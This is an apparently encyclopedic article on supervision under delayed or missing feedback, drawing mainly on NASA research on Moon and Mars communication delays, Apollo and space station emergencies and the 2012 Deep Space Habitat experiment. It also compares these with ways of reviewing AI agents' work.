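# Oversight of agents when feedback from supervisors arrives late or not at all

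## How supervision works when messages are delayed

Under delayed supervision, an agent works for a supervisor whose answers take noticeable time to arrive. The agent is a person, crew or machine doing a task set by the supervisor, who may correct or stop the work. Much of the research comes from spaceflight. Since the early 2000s, NASA has studied what happens to a crew when mission control, the ground team that directs and supports a spacecraft, can no longer answer at once. The same difficulty has since appeared with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to do things such as run code or send messages. Here the delay arises because an AI agent may work for hours before anyone looks at what it has done, not because of distance.

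### What mission control does for a crew

The crew of the International Space Station works with a large staff on the ground. In *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues count 15 to 20 specialists in the front room of mission control, who monitor the station's data, send commands to its systems, and follow the crew's work as it happens. They are supported by more specialists in back rooms and engineers in a separate evaluation room. During the day, the network includes over 80 people. Slides from a conference presentation of the same review (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) put these specialists' combined console experience at about 660 years.

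Ground controllers run much of the space station. They also watch astronauts through video feeds and can speak up before a wrong step does any damage. When something breaks, the ground does most of the diagnosis, partly because some of the necessary data exist only there. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, a set of slides by Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023), reports 33 station faults between 2001 and 2019 that were unforeseen, urgent and of unknown origin, or about 1.7 a year. A crew of four to six on the way to Mars would have to deal with such faults alone. The station has a ground team some 20 times that size. The researchers have replayed real emergencies with a delay added to study which duties would have to pass to the crew, and at what delay.

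### Three ways to supervise an AI agent

An AI agent's supervisor is often one user with a screen and a log of the agent's actions. That user can supervise the agent in roughly three ways.

One way to supervise an agent is to approve each action. Before running a command, changing a file or sending a message, the software shows the user what it is about to do and proceeds only if the user agrees. This can prevent mistakes, but the agent has to wait whenever the user is away, and a user who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands may stop reading them.

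Another way to supervise is to watch and interrupt. The agent acts without asking while the user follows the log and stops or redirects it when something looks wrong. Mission control mostly supervises a station crew this way. Mistakes happen, but they are short-lived if the user is really watching.

The user can also leave while the agent works and review the result afterwards, then accept it, send it back or undo it. This takes the least attention but gives errors the most time to spread.

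People mix these methods. A user might let an agent read files freely, insist on approving any deletion, and check everything else at the end of the day.

### Delays to the Moon and Mars

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, just under 300,000 kilometers per second, so distance sets a minimum for every delay. The Moon is 384,400 kilometers away on average, which gives a one-way delay (the time a message takes from sender to receiver) of 1.3 seconds. The Apollo crews had a round-trip delay (the time between sending a message and the earliest possible reply) of about three seconds, slightly more than the minimum of 2.6.

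NASA expects longer delays in Artemis, its current program of crewed lunar missions, because the radio links are now digital. *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* (2023), a technical report by Braided Communications for the European Space Agency, explains how digital links add delay. Equipment at one end samples the speech thousands of times a second, adds error-detecting codes, and converts the result into bits. Equipment at the other end reverses these steps, and routing the data between the two ends can add further delay. The company expected processing to contribute more to the lunar delay than distance does.

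The length of the communication delay for Artemis is uncertain, and the published figures are easy to misread because some are one-way and others are round-trip. Parisi and colleagues give a range of 4 to 14 seconds, which they label as round-trip and compare with Apollo's round-trip delay of three seconds. Their 2023 paper gives a round-trip range of 5 to 14 seconds. Both ranges would mean a delay of at most seven seconds each way.

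Later NASA documents assume longer delays. The 2024 slides give about 3 to 10 seconds one-way, and three documents from 2025 give 4 to 12 seconds one-way: *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues), *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* (Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues) and *Fly Me to the Moon* (Dev, Moody and colleagues). These numbers resemble the older ones but describe a delay nearly twice as long. The best current estimate is 4 to 12 seconds each way, or 8 to 24 seconds for a reply. That estimate could still change, since *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* lists optical links and the signal paths through the lunar lander as major unknowns, and Braided Communications reported estimates as high as 20 seconds one-way.

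For Mars, distance matters far more than processing. NASA's *Mars in the Night Sky* gives a range of about 56 to 400 million kilometers, and the Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers* gives 55.7 to 401 million. Dividing by the speed of light yields one-way delays of 3.1 to 22.3 minutes. (The 2024 slides have a maximum of 24 minutes, which is more than the distance allows.)

| Location of the crew | One-way delay | Earliest possible reply |
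|---|---|---|
| Moon, Apollo missions | 1.3 seconds | about 3 seconds |
| Moon, Artemis missions (estimate) | 4–12 seconds | 8–24 seconds |
| Mars at its closest | 3.1 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 22.3 minutes | 44.6 minutes |

A crew at Mars would face delays near the high end of the range. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd computed the one-way delay day by day for four possible missions leaving Earth in 2039. The delay starts at zero and peaks at 21 to 22 minutes between the 400th and 500th day. Near Mars, it is 17 to 20 minutes on the short-stay missions and 15 to 21 minutes on the long-stay ones. Twenty minutes is therefore a fair round number for the one-way delay at Mars.

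Few experiments have used the delays that crews will have. Karasinski and colleagues found 15 studies that were relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of delay. Most used one-way delays of 50 seconds or more, and only two looked at delays under 15 seconds. Parisi and colleagues found no study of problem-solving at a delay of 22 minutes; the four papers on problem-solving under Mars-like delay all used five minutes. Extrapolating to fill these gaps is risky because the Moon and Mars differ in more than the length of the delay. Upasani and colleagues point out that live guidance from the ground is impossible at Mars but may still be feasible at the Moon, though with a high workload.

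### Blackouts

A blackout is a period in which no messages pass. The simplest cause is a solid body blocking the signal. When the Artemis II crew flew behind the Moon in April 2026, mission control lost contact for about 40 minutes, as Gulf News' *Signal cut, signal restored* (2026) reported. NASA is working with companies on lunar relays that would eliminate such gaps.

Mars has a longer blackout about every 26 months, during solar conjunction, when the Sun is between Mars and Earth. Charged particles around the Sun distort signals that pass close to it, so contact can fail even when the Sun doesn't completely cover Mars. The length of the blackout depends on the radio band. McBrayer and colleagues calculated how long Mars stays within a given angle of the Sun as seen from Earth. The average is 2.9 days within one degree, roughly the limit for the most resistant band they consider, and 19.6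 days within three degrees. They assume a limit of two degrees, which gives about 13 days for a crew on a long stay at Mars. A crew on a short stay would lose contact for 20 or 21 days, a couple of months after starting home.

Operators of Mars robots prepare for conjunction by suspending activity and putting the machines into a safe mode, but a crew has to keep living and working. Planners know the dates years ahead and can schedule landings and launches to avoid them. They could also station a relay spacecraft on Earth's orbital path, well ahead of or behind the planet, to send signals around the Sun. This would spare the crew two or three weeks of silence, though McBrayer and colleagues calculate that it would add about five minutes to the one-way delay.

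### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Marquez (2022), in *Promoting Astronaut Autonomy in Human Spaceflight Missions*, lists three ways distance can weaken contact with a supervisor: messages take longer, the link carries less data, and there are periods with little or no communication. With AI agents, we also need to distinguish a fourth case, in which the supervisor could answer immediately but seldom looks.

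When feedback is delayed, every message gets through, but it arrives late. A crew at Mars could have the full attention of 80 specialists around the clock and still wait 40 minutes for a reply. When feedback is infrequent, the link may be instantaneous, but the supervisor rarely uses it, as when a user checks on an AI agent once in the morning and once in the evening. Feedback with little detail, such as a bare "no" or a score without a reason, may be prompt and regular but still leave the agent guessing. Sometimes the supervisor has seen too little to say more. On Artemis II, for example, NASA planned to compress the spacecraft's data after they reached Earth, at some cost in image and video quality. A crew in a communications blackout gets no feedback, and neither does an AI agent whose user never reads the log.

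Infrequent feedback, delay, missing detail and blackouts call for different remedies. Checking more often fixes infrequent feedback but doesn't shorten the 20 minutes a signal takes to arrive from Mars. A fuller message makes up for missing detail, and it also helps with delay because it can save a round of questions. Only preparation helps with a blackout, such as giving the agent instructions, data and authority before contact ends.

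Delay can also make feedback less frequent. Karasinski and colleagues interviewed researchers and participants in simulated missions, who commonly reported that people under delay switched from voice to text, wrote longer messages and, over time, sent fewer of them. An experiment that delays messages may therefore measure the effects of both delay and infrequent feedback.

### Steering a task and training a model

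Feedback to an AI agent has two uses, and lateness affects them differently. The first is steering a task under way, as when a user tells the agent that it is working in the wrong folder. The message changes what the agent does next, and its effect normally ends with the task. The second is training, in which developers collect judgments on what a model has done and use them to adjust the model's parameters, so that it behaves differently in later tasks too.

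Feedback meant to steer an agent during a task must arrive while the agent can still act on it. Advice to close a valve is useless once the tank is empty. Feedback used for training can arrive a day after the work ended, provided the developers can work out which of the agent's many actions deserved the praise or blame. That gets harder as tasks get longer, and a fast connection would not solve it. A correction sent to steer the agent can also be used for training if a developer records it.

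Experiments with crews deal almost entirely with steering, which means guiding an agent during a task. Their closest counterpart to training an AI model is the instruction astronauts receive before a flight and the debriefing after it. The findings on late advice from mission control may therefore apply to a user who corrects an AI agent mid-task, but they are much less relevant to training the underlying model.

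### How far an error runs before correction

Simple arithmetic gives a first idea of how much can go wrong before a supervisor's correction takes effect:

time uncorrected = time until the supervisor looks + time to decide + travel time in both directions

Suppose a crew at Mars makes a mistake that is visible in its data, and mission control is watching continuously. The data take 20 minutes to reach Earth, the controllers take five minutes to decide, and their answer takes another 20 minutes to arrive, so the error continues for 45 minutes before the crew hears back. If the controllers need 15 minutes to decide, it continues for 55. At the Moon, with a controller who reacts in five seconds, the same calculation gives about eight seconds for Apollo and 13 to 29 seconds for Artemis.

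Messages reach an AI agent almost instantly, so the delay in correcting it depends almost entirely on when somebody checks its work. An agent that takes five actions a minute and is reviewed after eight hours will have taken 5 × 60 × 8 = 2,400 actions before the review. If the first action was a mistake, all the others may rest on it. If the mistake is equally likely at any point in the run, about 1,200 actions follow it on average. The same agent on Mars, watched continuously, would take only 225 actions in the 45 minutes before a correction arrived. An agent left alone for an eight-hour working day can therefore go uncorrected more than ten times as long.

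The calculation assumes that the supervisor catches the error at the next review. If each review has only a 50% chance of catching it, an error made just after one review will last for two review periods on average, or 16 hours and 4,800 actions.

When a supervisor approves each action, errors don't accumulate, but the agent must wait for every approval. At Mars, each approval would take 45 minutes, so approving 2,400 actions would take 75 days.

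Minutes of delay and numbers of actions don't measure harm directly, because some actions are harder to undo than others. A thousand edits to a draft are easy to discard, while a single deleted archive may be gone for good. A correction can also be out of date when it arrives. An answer that reaches the crew at Mars is based on data 45 minutes old, and the crew has been acting in the meantime. *Decision Freshness Boundaries Under Delayed Supervision in Lunar Surface Operations* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes the term "decision freshness" for whether a supervisor's input is still valid when someone acts on it. How long input stays valid depends on the task. Advice from Earth about next week's schedule is still valid when it arrives, but advice about a fast leak probably isn't.

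## Apollo and space station emergencies replayed with a delay

How much a late correction matters depends on what the supervisor would have corrected. Parisi and colleagues studied this by searching the transcripts and records of Apollo and space station missions for moments when the ground had to act or give directions quickly. They then replayed these moments on paper with every message delayed, using round-trip delays of 5 to 14 seconds for the Moon and 40 minutes for Mars. They shifted the messages along a timeline and worked out what would have happened, including what the crew would have had to do in the meantime.

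### Four duties of the ground

Parisi and colleagues divide the ground's safety-critical work into four duties, and their slides give an example of each. Direct control means steering the spacecraft or sending commands to its systems. Oversight and guidance means watching the crew do a task and talking them through it. Decision-making means choosing what to do when there is little time, and problem-solving means finding out what has gone wrong when nobody knows the cause. As the delay grows, the crew has to take over these duties in that order.

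| Round-trip delay | Duty that passes to the crew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Direct control | Landing the Apollo 11 lunar module by hand |
| 5–10 seconds | Oversight and guidance | Spacewalks, assembly work, ultrasound scans with a doctor on the ground |
| 1–5 minutes | Urgent decision-making | Restarting a critical system that has shut down |
| About 10 minutes | Urgent problem-solving | Tracing a dangerous fault of unknown origin |

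The thresholds are the researchers' own estimates, which they call "notional". Only the first is based on flight experience, since Apollo crews piloted their own landings with a delay of about three seconds. There were no mission data for longer delays when Parisi and colleagues wrote in 2023. Their 2024 review repeats the thresholds with the same warning.

If the estimates are roughly right, the 8 to 24 seconds now expected for a reply during Artemis would prevent most live oversight by teams on the ground. A crew at Mars would probably wait half an hour or more for a reply, so it would have to make urgent decisions and solve urgent problems alone. Teams on the ground would still do the slower analysis and planning, for which they will always have more people and expertise.

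### Apollo 16: corrections during a moonwalk

At the end of the first Apollo 16 moonwalk, John Young and Charlie Duke were packing up beside the lunar module while controllers in Houston watched them on television. Tony England, who spoke to the crew for mission control, told Young that Duke had loose straps on his tool harness and might snag them. About seven minutes later, England advised against carrying a large unbagged rock into the cabin because it would spread dust. Parisi and colleagues replay this conversation with a six-second delay each way and conclude that mission control might have spoken too late.

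The transcript makes that doubtful in these two cases. *EVA-1 Closeout* (Jones, 1997) gives the time of each remark. Duke started up the ladder 11 minutes after the warning about the straps, and the crew carried up the bag of samples more than 13 minutes after the advice about the rock. Both messages would still have been useful ten seconds later, unless a strap had caught in that time.

A better example of late advice comes earlier in the same transcript. England asked the crew to pack Duke's sample bag in the rock box instead of Young's, but Duke had already emptied Young's bag into it. The request was late because the controllers had been debating the question among themselves, so a faster signal would not have helped. Duke found room for the contents of both bags, so the delay did no harm.

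Without live oversight, the astronauts would have had to inspect each other, which they were able to do. After Young dealt with Duke's straps, Duke checked Young and found "a couple dangling" that England had not mentioned. A line in the checklist could have prompted the same inspection. Parisi and colleagues accept that slips like these look minor individually, but suspect that many of them could add up to serious trouble. They say this needs more research.

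### Apollo 13: starting the lunar module

On Apollo 13, an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon and left the command module with one working fuel cell, which was running out of oxygen. The crew had to use the lunar module as a lifeboat. *Day 3, part 3* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2019) annotates the transcript of what followed. About an hour and a half after the explosion, a controller estimated that the last fuel cell would run for another 18 minutes.

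In that time, the crew had to power up the lunar module and copy the navigation data from the command module's computer. Copying the data alone normally took about 20 minutes, and the full start-up procedure was 59 pages long and took several hours. Mission control therefore shortened the procedure as it went, telling the crew which steps to do and which to skip. After one four-line instruction, the crew asked five questions to confirm almost every line and received five answers, all in a little over two minutes.

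Even a lunar delay would slow this kind of supervision. If each answer had taken 14 seconds instead of Apollo's three, those five questions would have taken nearly a minute longer. Fifty such questions would have taken about nine minutes longer, or half the time the crew thought they had. At the 24 seconds now possible for Artemis, the fifty questions would have taken more than 17 minutes longer.

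Even with a live link, however, the crew missed the estimated deadline, finishing the alignment of the lunar module's navigation system about 41 minutes late. They could still finish because the fuel cell lasted for 46 minutes and they had connected a battery that they would later need for re-entry. If they had taken nine minutes longer, they would have finished on that battery alone. Woods and colleagues point out that losing the navigation data wouldn't have doomed the crew either, since the lunar module could have determined its orientation from scratch. An experienced astronaut in mission control had warned that this would be difficult.

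With a Mars delay, the estimated 18 minutes would have run out before any answer arrived. The crew would have needed a short emergency checklist on board, or enough knowledge to choose the steps themselves. Flight director Glynn Lunney hoped to find such a checklist, but an earlier part of the Apollo Flight Journal explains that the existing lifeboat plans were for other situations, such as two astronauts stranded in lunar orbit.

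The crew might have managed some of this without help. Jack Swigert had proposed transferring the alignment to the lunar module more than four minutes before the 18-minute estimate. Mission control told him not to worry about it yet, then sent up a similar procedure 27 minutes after his proposal. The controllers also made a serious mistake when they had Swigert switch off the command module's attitude control, which keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way, before the lunar module could take over. The joined spacecraft had no active attitude control for several minutes.

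### The space station's cooling failure of 2013

On December 11, 2013, a pump in one of the space station's two external cooling loops shut down because the loop had become too cold. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues reconstruct the response in *Extreme Problem Solving II*. The shutdown put about half of the station's equipment at risk of overheating. A flight controller began restarting the pump within minutes, while others decided which systems to switch off and which to move to backup cooling. The crew carried on with their normal work.

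Half an hour later, the controllers noticed that the loop was still too cold, even though the pump was running and they had commanded a valve to make the fluid bypass the cooling equipment. They began testing the valve while engineers searched its history and manufacturing records, which existed only on the ground. The investigation ran around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts eventually had to replace the pump module on a spacewalk.

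Parisi and colleagues then move the first two hours to a spacecraft on its way to Mars, with a crew of four and a 20-minute delay each way. The crew must interpret about 30 alarms in the first half hour. Two astronauts restart the pump, one following the procedure and the other checking each step, while the remaining two decide which equipment to switch off. If the ground team works on the problem for 15 minutes, its first advice arrives after 55 minutes.

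By then the crew must also have found the faulty valve. Equipment overheats while the pump is off, but if the crew restarts the pump with the valve stuck, dangerously cold fluid could freeze a heat exchanger, break it and release ammonia. Mission control couldn't test the valve remotely, since controllers avoid sending commands when they don't know the spacecraft's present state. The crew would have to test it, perhaps with onboard software that diagnoses faults.

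Supervision would therefore come too late for the restart, the switching-off of equipment and the first tests of the valve. Engineers' help would still be valuable in the rest of the 12-day investigation, because a 40-minute wait hardly matters when they are comparing records over several days. The final repair would depend on whether the crew had a spare pump module and could carry out the spacewalk without live guidance.

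This is the most convincing of the three replays, because the crew would have to act well before the first advice could reach them. But it also overstates how well the real ground team did. NASA said on the first day that the crew and station had been in no danger, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Statement on Space Station Cooling Loop Shut Down*. NASA's *ISS Columbus Heat Exchanger Close Call Investigation Case Study* later reported that engineers worked on the valve for days, but no one recognized what was happening to the core temperature of a heat exchanger connected to Columbus, the European laboratory. Another NASA report explains that this temperature fell over a couple of days because the valve had failed. The station thus came close to the accident that Parisi and colleagues fear for a Mars crew, even though it had a full ground team and a live link. A delay of 20 minutes would have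 made little difference to a danger that grew unnoticed over days.

### What the replays assume

A replay delays the messages but keeps the crew's behavior as it was with a live link. This probably exaggerates the harm from the delay in some cases. The Apollo 13 crew asked for confirmation line by line because answers came back in seconds. A crew expecting to wait might have asked all their questions at once, or gone ahead with the steps they were sure of. They would also have trained differently, with procedures written for people working alone.

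Parisi and colleagues also looked for cases in which success required quick action by the ground, so we can't use them to estimate how often a delay would be harmless or would spare a crew from a hasty instruction. On Apollo 16, England gave Young a direction for an astronomical camera that pointed it straight at the lunar module. Young objected a little over a minute later and got a new target about a minute after that. At the debriefing, he called such changes "an inexcusable waste of time on the Moon". With a delay, the ground might send fewer changes, but the crew's corrections of bad ones would also arrive later.

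Other assumptions make the replays too optimistic. Station crews don't normally see most of the data that controllers monitor, and their training is broad, so they lack a controller's years of practice on one system. Parisi and colleagues call their Mars timeline "optimistic" because it assumes the crew notices the fault, identifies the valve and restarts the pump in time, when a real crew might do none of these things.

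The replays are good evidence of which tasks can't wait for an answer from Earth, but much weaker evidence of how well a crew would do them. Parisi and colleagues therefore call for simulations with realistic faults and delays.

### How likely and how serious NASA considers the risk

In *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022) estimate a more than 10% chance of a safety-critical anomaly that needs an urgent response, even on a mission of less than 30 days. They base this estimate on past failure rates. The space station has averaged 1.7 urgent faults a year, including an early phase with three or four a year. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on the ground's expertise during a significant anomaly. The accompanying slides by Buckland and colleagues list 362 anomalies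 of all kinds on the 11 missions, of which 35, about three per flight, needed urgent diagnosis.

We can check the 10% figure by assuming that faults occur at random at the station's average rate:

chance of at least one urgent fault in 30 days = 1 − e^(−1.7 × 30/365) ≈ 13%

The early rate gives 22 to 28%. For a ten-day flight, though, the average rate gives about 5%, so for the shortest missions the claim depends mostly on Apollo, where such problems were far more common. For the Mars missions in the slides, which last 730 to 1,224 days, the station's average rate implies three to six urgent faults. These figures describe the chance that something breaks, and nobody has measured the chance that the crew fails to deal with it at these delays.

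NASA's Human System Risk Board scores each risk for likelihood and consequence. In 2022, it gave this risk a likelihood of five for every type of mission. The consequence score rose from two in low Earth orbit, where NASA accepts the risk, to three on the lunar surface, four on a preparatory Mars mission of under a year, and five on a full Mars mission. The board rated the risk red, or high, for the lunar surface and Mars because the crew or the mission could be lost. NASA has since renamed the risk, but its *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*, updated in September 2025, describes the same concern. The ratings reflect how hard it would be to send spare parts or bring the crew home, as well as the effect of delay.

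## The Deep Space Habitat experiment of 2012

In May and June 2012, ten years before its risk board gave these scores, NASA ran an experiment at Johnson Space Center in Houston in which crews and flight controllers had to deal with faults with a real delay on their messages. In *Autonomous Mission Operations*, Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues wanted to know how a delay affects the way mission control already worked, and whether new software could make up for some of the live help that crews would lose.

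The crews worked in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up of a spacecraft's quarters that Kennedy and Gill (2013) describe as a medium-fidelity prototype. According to SpaceRef's *Media Invited to NASA’s Newest Communications-Delay Tests*, they simulated the return leg of a 386-day mission, after 30 days exploring an asteroid.

### Crews, schedule and faults

Each of the four crews had a commander who had flown in space and three experienced trainers or flight controllers. Eight more flight controllers supported them from a room in the mission control building.

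In every run, the crew had two hours to complete the same 12 activities. Most were housekeeping, such as changing air filters, measuring noise and searching for a lost canister. A few required mission control's help, such as refilling the tank that watered the crew's plants and surveying the outside of the habitat for meteor damage. The crew also had to photograph a worn exercise machine and wait for permission to use it.

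The one-way delay was 1.2 or 5 seconds in some runs, 50 seconds in others and 300 seconds in the rest. A reply took at least 100 seconds with the 50-second delay and at least ten minutes with the 300-second delay. By the rough thresholds that researchers later proposed, the crew would have to make urgent decisions itself with either wait, and would also have to solve urgent problems itself with the longer one.

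Some runs were routine. In others, a valve in the water system stuck fully open after 30 minutes, and a power converter failed 45 minutes later while its switch still showed "on". Frank and colleagues designed both faults so that the cause wasn't obvious. In the medical runs, one crew member acted out the symptoms of an illness, which a crewmate had to diagnose with an ultrasound machine. Todd Quasny, who played the medical officer but had no medical training, said that consulting doctors with a ten-minute wait was "a daunting task". His account is on the project's blog, along with the commanders' reports on their runs and Rush's explanation of the schedule, *The Planning Science behind The Autonomous Mission Operations Research Project*.

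### What the new tools replaced

Every crew did its runs twice. In May, crews had roughly the tools of a space station crew: voice links, procedures in PDF files, and alarms that went off when a reading left its permitted range. In June, they had new tools, each replacing an exchange that a delay makes slow.

Text messages replaced some voice communication. People have to catch a spoken message as it arrives, and with a one-way delay of 300 seconds, someone who misses part of it waits ten minutes for a repeat. Frank and colleagues suspected that many people wouldn't bother to ask for one. A text message stays on the screen, so people can reread it. The crew started all text exchanges with the ground, and both sides were supposed to use voice for anything urgent.

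The crew and mission control shared a display called WebPD, which showed the steps of a procedure with a bar marking the current one. The crew could also read data and send commands from the same screen. Controllers saw the display 50 or 300 seconds late, but they no longer had to ask how far the crew had got and wait for the answer.

Automatic diagnosis let crews handle some electrical faults without expert help from Earth. The old alarms reported only that a reading was out of range, and one crew got a flood of them when the power converter failed. The new software had a model of how the parts of the electrical system depended on each other. When a reading was bad, the software treated every part that reading depended on as a possible cause and combined several readings to narrow the list, ideally to one part. It then recommended a procedure that the crew could start right away, much as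 an AI agent can use a proof checker without waiting for its user. Because the model covered only the electrical system, the software could diagnose the converter but apparently not the stuck valve, and it didn't help with the medical cases.

### Nearly as much work done, with more effort

Frank and colleagues expected crews to complete fewer activities with a longer delay and more with the new tools. On average, crews completed about one activity fewer with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second one, and roughly the same number with either set of tools. The researchers think the schedule was easy enough for crews to make up for the delay by trying harder. If so, the delay should have affected how hard they worked.

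To measure this, participants rated each run on the Bedford workload scale, which runs from one to ten. Roscoe explains that researchers at Bedford in England developed the scale with test pilots and based it on spare capacity, so a rating depends on how much attention someone would have had left for another task. Ratings of one to three mean that the workload is satisfactory, four to six that it should be reduced, and seven to nine that it is intolerable for the task.

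Participants rated how difficult it was to coordinate with the other side, from one to five. With the old tools, the crews' average rating rose from 3.25 at a 50-second delay to 4.1 at 300 seconds. With the new tools, it fell slightly as the delay grew, to just above three.

Frank and colleagues tested the differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the scatter in the ratings. It gives a ratio, F, and the probability, p, of an F at least that large if the condition had no effect. All the F values below have 1 and 12 degrees of freedom.

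| Rating | Longer delay | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Crew workload | No overall effect | No overall effect |
| Controllers' workload | Higher (F = 4.12, p < 0.07) | Lower (F = 3.99, p < 0.07) |
| Coordination, rated by crew | Harder (F = 7.57, p ≈ 0.02) | Easier (F = 9.55, p < 0.01) |
| Coordination, rated by controllers | Harder (F = 5.31, p < 0.05) | Easier (F = 14.5, p < 0.01) |

(For the effect of delay on the crews' coordination, the paper prints p < 0.01, but an F of 7.57 gives about 0.018.)

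The effect of delay on crew workload depended on the tools (F = 10.36, p < 0.01). The longer delay significantly raised workload with the old tools but not with the new ones. This finding is narrower than the claim in the paper's summary that workload rose with delay and fell with the new tools. The evidence suggests that the new tools reduced crew workload at a delay of 300 seconds, but there is no good evidence that they did so at 50 seconds.

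The controllers' results are weaker still, since neither effect on their workload reaches the usual standard of p < 0.05. Four of the eight controllers had so little to do that Frank and colleagues tested only the four busiest positions, based on ratings from the May runs: the flight director, the controller who spoke to the crew, the planner and the science controller. Positions picked for high ratings tend to score lower the next time, so some of the drop in June could be chance.

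The tests of coordination provide stronger evidence, but the experiment had only four crews and didn't have a separate team of controllers for each.

### Starting something else while waiting

Several crew members blamed the extra workload on coordination with mission control. For example, the crew needed permission to use the exercise machine, and controllers took 20 minutes to analyze the photos. With a one-way delay of 300 seconds, the crew had to wait at least 30 minutes after sending the photos. That was a quarter of the run, and the crew had other tasks to do.

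Crews started new tasks while they waited for answers from mission control, and had to return to the old ones when an answer came. One participant wrote that this made it hard to keep one's place in a procedure. Another wrote everything down, never knowing soon enough whether mission control had received a message or file, in case it had to be sent again "minutes after I'd dumped the details from my buffer". Doing other work during the wait helps explain why crews completed almost as many activities at the longer delay, but it gave them more to remember.

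When mission control's reply was delayed, the crew could wait for it or go ahead without it. Rex Walheim, one of the commanders, wrote on the project's blog that a 50-second delay was "about on the borderline" between pressing on alone and waiting for instructions when something went wrong. With a 300-second delay, another commander, Lee Morin, often had to choose between waiting and telling mission control what the crew was going to do.

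Morin's crew also had to make that choice at the 50-second delay, when the valve stuck. Water was flowing fast enough to damage the plumbing, so the crew shut it off without waiting for mission control. Transferring the rest of the water could wait, so the crew then worked with mission control to move it through backup pipes.

The new text messaging let crew members finish what they were doing before they read an answer from mission control, and the new diagnosis software sometimes meant that they didn't need one. One participant had already completed the recommended procedure by the time mission control confirmed it.

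### More visibility, more to watch

Almost all of the crew members' comments on the new tools were about having less to do. The crew no longer had to listen constantly for calls or write down what they heard, and the controllers could follow the crew's progress without asking.

Controllers were more divided. One wrote that texting made talking to the crew much less work, since it consisted of scanning the screen for messages and progress. Others had trouble keeping track of two text windows as well as the voice channels. One found the workload more noticeable "because we actually had insight into the progress of the procedure".

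Frank and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two jobs. A display that automatically reported the crew's progress saved the crew work, because their job was to carry out the activities. The controllers had to know what the crew was doing, so every new source of information gave them one more thing to check. With the old tools, they had much less to follow between calls.

The new tools seem to have saved the controllers some work, since their workload ratings were marginally lower in June. But the tools protected only the crews from the effect of the delay. The controllers' workload rose by about the same amount with either set of tools when the delay went from 50 to 300 seconds.

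The two sides also talked less. To check whether people had just switched from voice to text, Frank and colleagues converted the text messages into speaking time at two words per second. Total communication was still lower with the new tools, so some exchanges had evidently become unnecessary. Text made up only 11% of the total at a 50-second delay and 13% at a 300-second delay.

Some of that talk had been useful, though, because a spoken report to mission control also informs the crewmates who overhear it. During a June run with a 300-second delay, Walheim noted that with so little on the voice channel it was "harder to keep tabs on what the rest of the crew is doing".

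### Practice, bundled tools and short runs

The experiment's biggest weakness is that every crew used the new tools second. Each crew repeated the same schedule in June, with the same delays and types of scenario as in May. Even the two illnesses, urinary retention in May and a kidney stone in June, began with similar symptoms and called for a similar ultrasound examination. On the first day, Walheim wrote that it "almost feels like we have been here before".

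All four crews had the tools in the same order, when half should have started with the new ones. Some of the improvement in coordination could therefore come from practice, although the crews also had to spend part of June learning the tools.

Practice is a less convincing explanation for the pattern in crew workload. Familiarity with the schedule should have made the runs easier at both delays, but the new tools seem to have helped mainly at 300 seconds. Crews may still have learned to cope with long waits in particular. The order of the delays is less of a concern because it varied. One crew worked at 50, 300 and 50 seconds in a single day, and another at 300, 300 and 50.

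The experiment also cannot show which tool helped. The crews got text messages, the shared display, the diagnosis software and a program for rearranging their own schedule all at once. A longer period of preparation also replaced the opening conference with mission control. The June crews had more freedom to act, too, whereas in May mission control had led operations as it does today. *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay* (Rader, Reagan and colleagues, 2015) lists as an open question what would happen if a crew had autonomy without the tools. Frank and colleagues suggest testing the tools separately.

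The experiment also lacks a usable comparison with nearly live contact. Frank and colleagues had to drop the runs with delays of 1.2 and 5 seconds from the analysis because the effect of the short delay could not be separated from the effect of how much training people had had. The results show what changes between delays of 50 and 300 seconds, but not how much harm a 50-second delay does compared with nearly live contact.

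The runs were also short and fairly easy. With a delay of 300 seconds each way, a two-hour run has time for at most 12 questions and answers in sequence. People can work harder for two hours, but perhaps not for months. Participants rated the simulation's realism 3.1 out of five on average, mostly because the habitat was much simpler than a real spacecraft. Frank and colleagues conclude that they underestimated the effect of delay, especially in dangerous emergencies. That seems likely, since a crew with no attention to spare can't make up for a delay by working harder, but they didn't test crews under that much pressure.

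### Seven months on the space station

The project's next step dealt with some of these limits. Frank, Iverson and colleagues had astronauts on the space station manage two of its systems, a water quality analyzer and a set of non-critical laptops. New software helped them plan, monitor the systems and diagnose faults, which ground controllers had done before.

Frank (2019) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that the crews managed the systems on 22 occasions over the seven-month trial. The researchers could check the right answer for only one of the two systems, the water analyzer, where the crews and software together succeeded 88% of the time. That is encouraging for people taking over specialists' work, but a 12% failure rate would be far too high for a system that keeps the crew alive.

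NASA has yet to finish the hardware and software that a Mars crew would need to respond to problems without live support. The mid-2025 slides *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) still described "early progress" toward these tools.

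## Delayed conversation in laboratories, undersea missions and the space station

In the Deep Space Habitat, a longer delay made it harder for crews and controllers to coordinate, even when the crew finished nearly all its work. Other experiments have looked more closely at the conversation. When people talk over a live link, they assume with each remark that the other side has heard the previous one, but with a delay, both sides often speak before that is true.

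### How replies go astray

Suppose the one-way delay is five minutes and mission control asks a question at noon. The crew hears it at 12:05, so the answer can't arrive before 12:10. If the crew sends a message about something else at 12:03, it reaches Earth at 12:08, and a controller waiting for the answer may mistake it for the reply. Karasinski and colleagues summarize a 2013 analysis by Fischer, Mosier and Orasanu, which found that in the Deep Space Habitat, messages from different speakers overlapped or arrived out of sequence.

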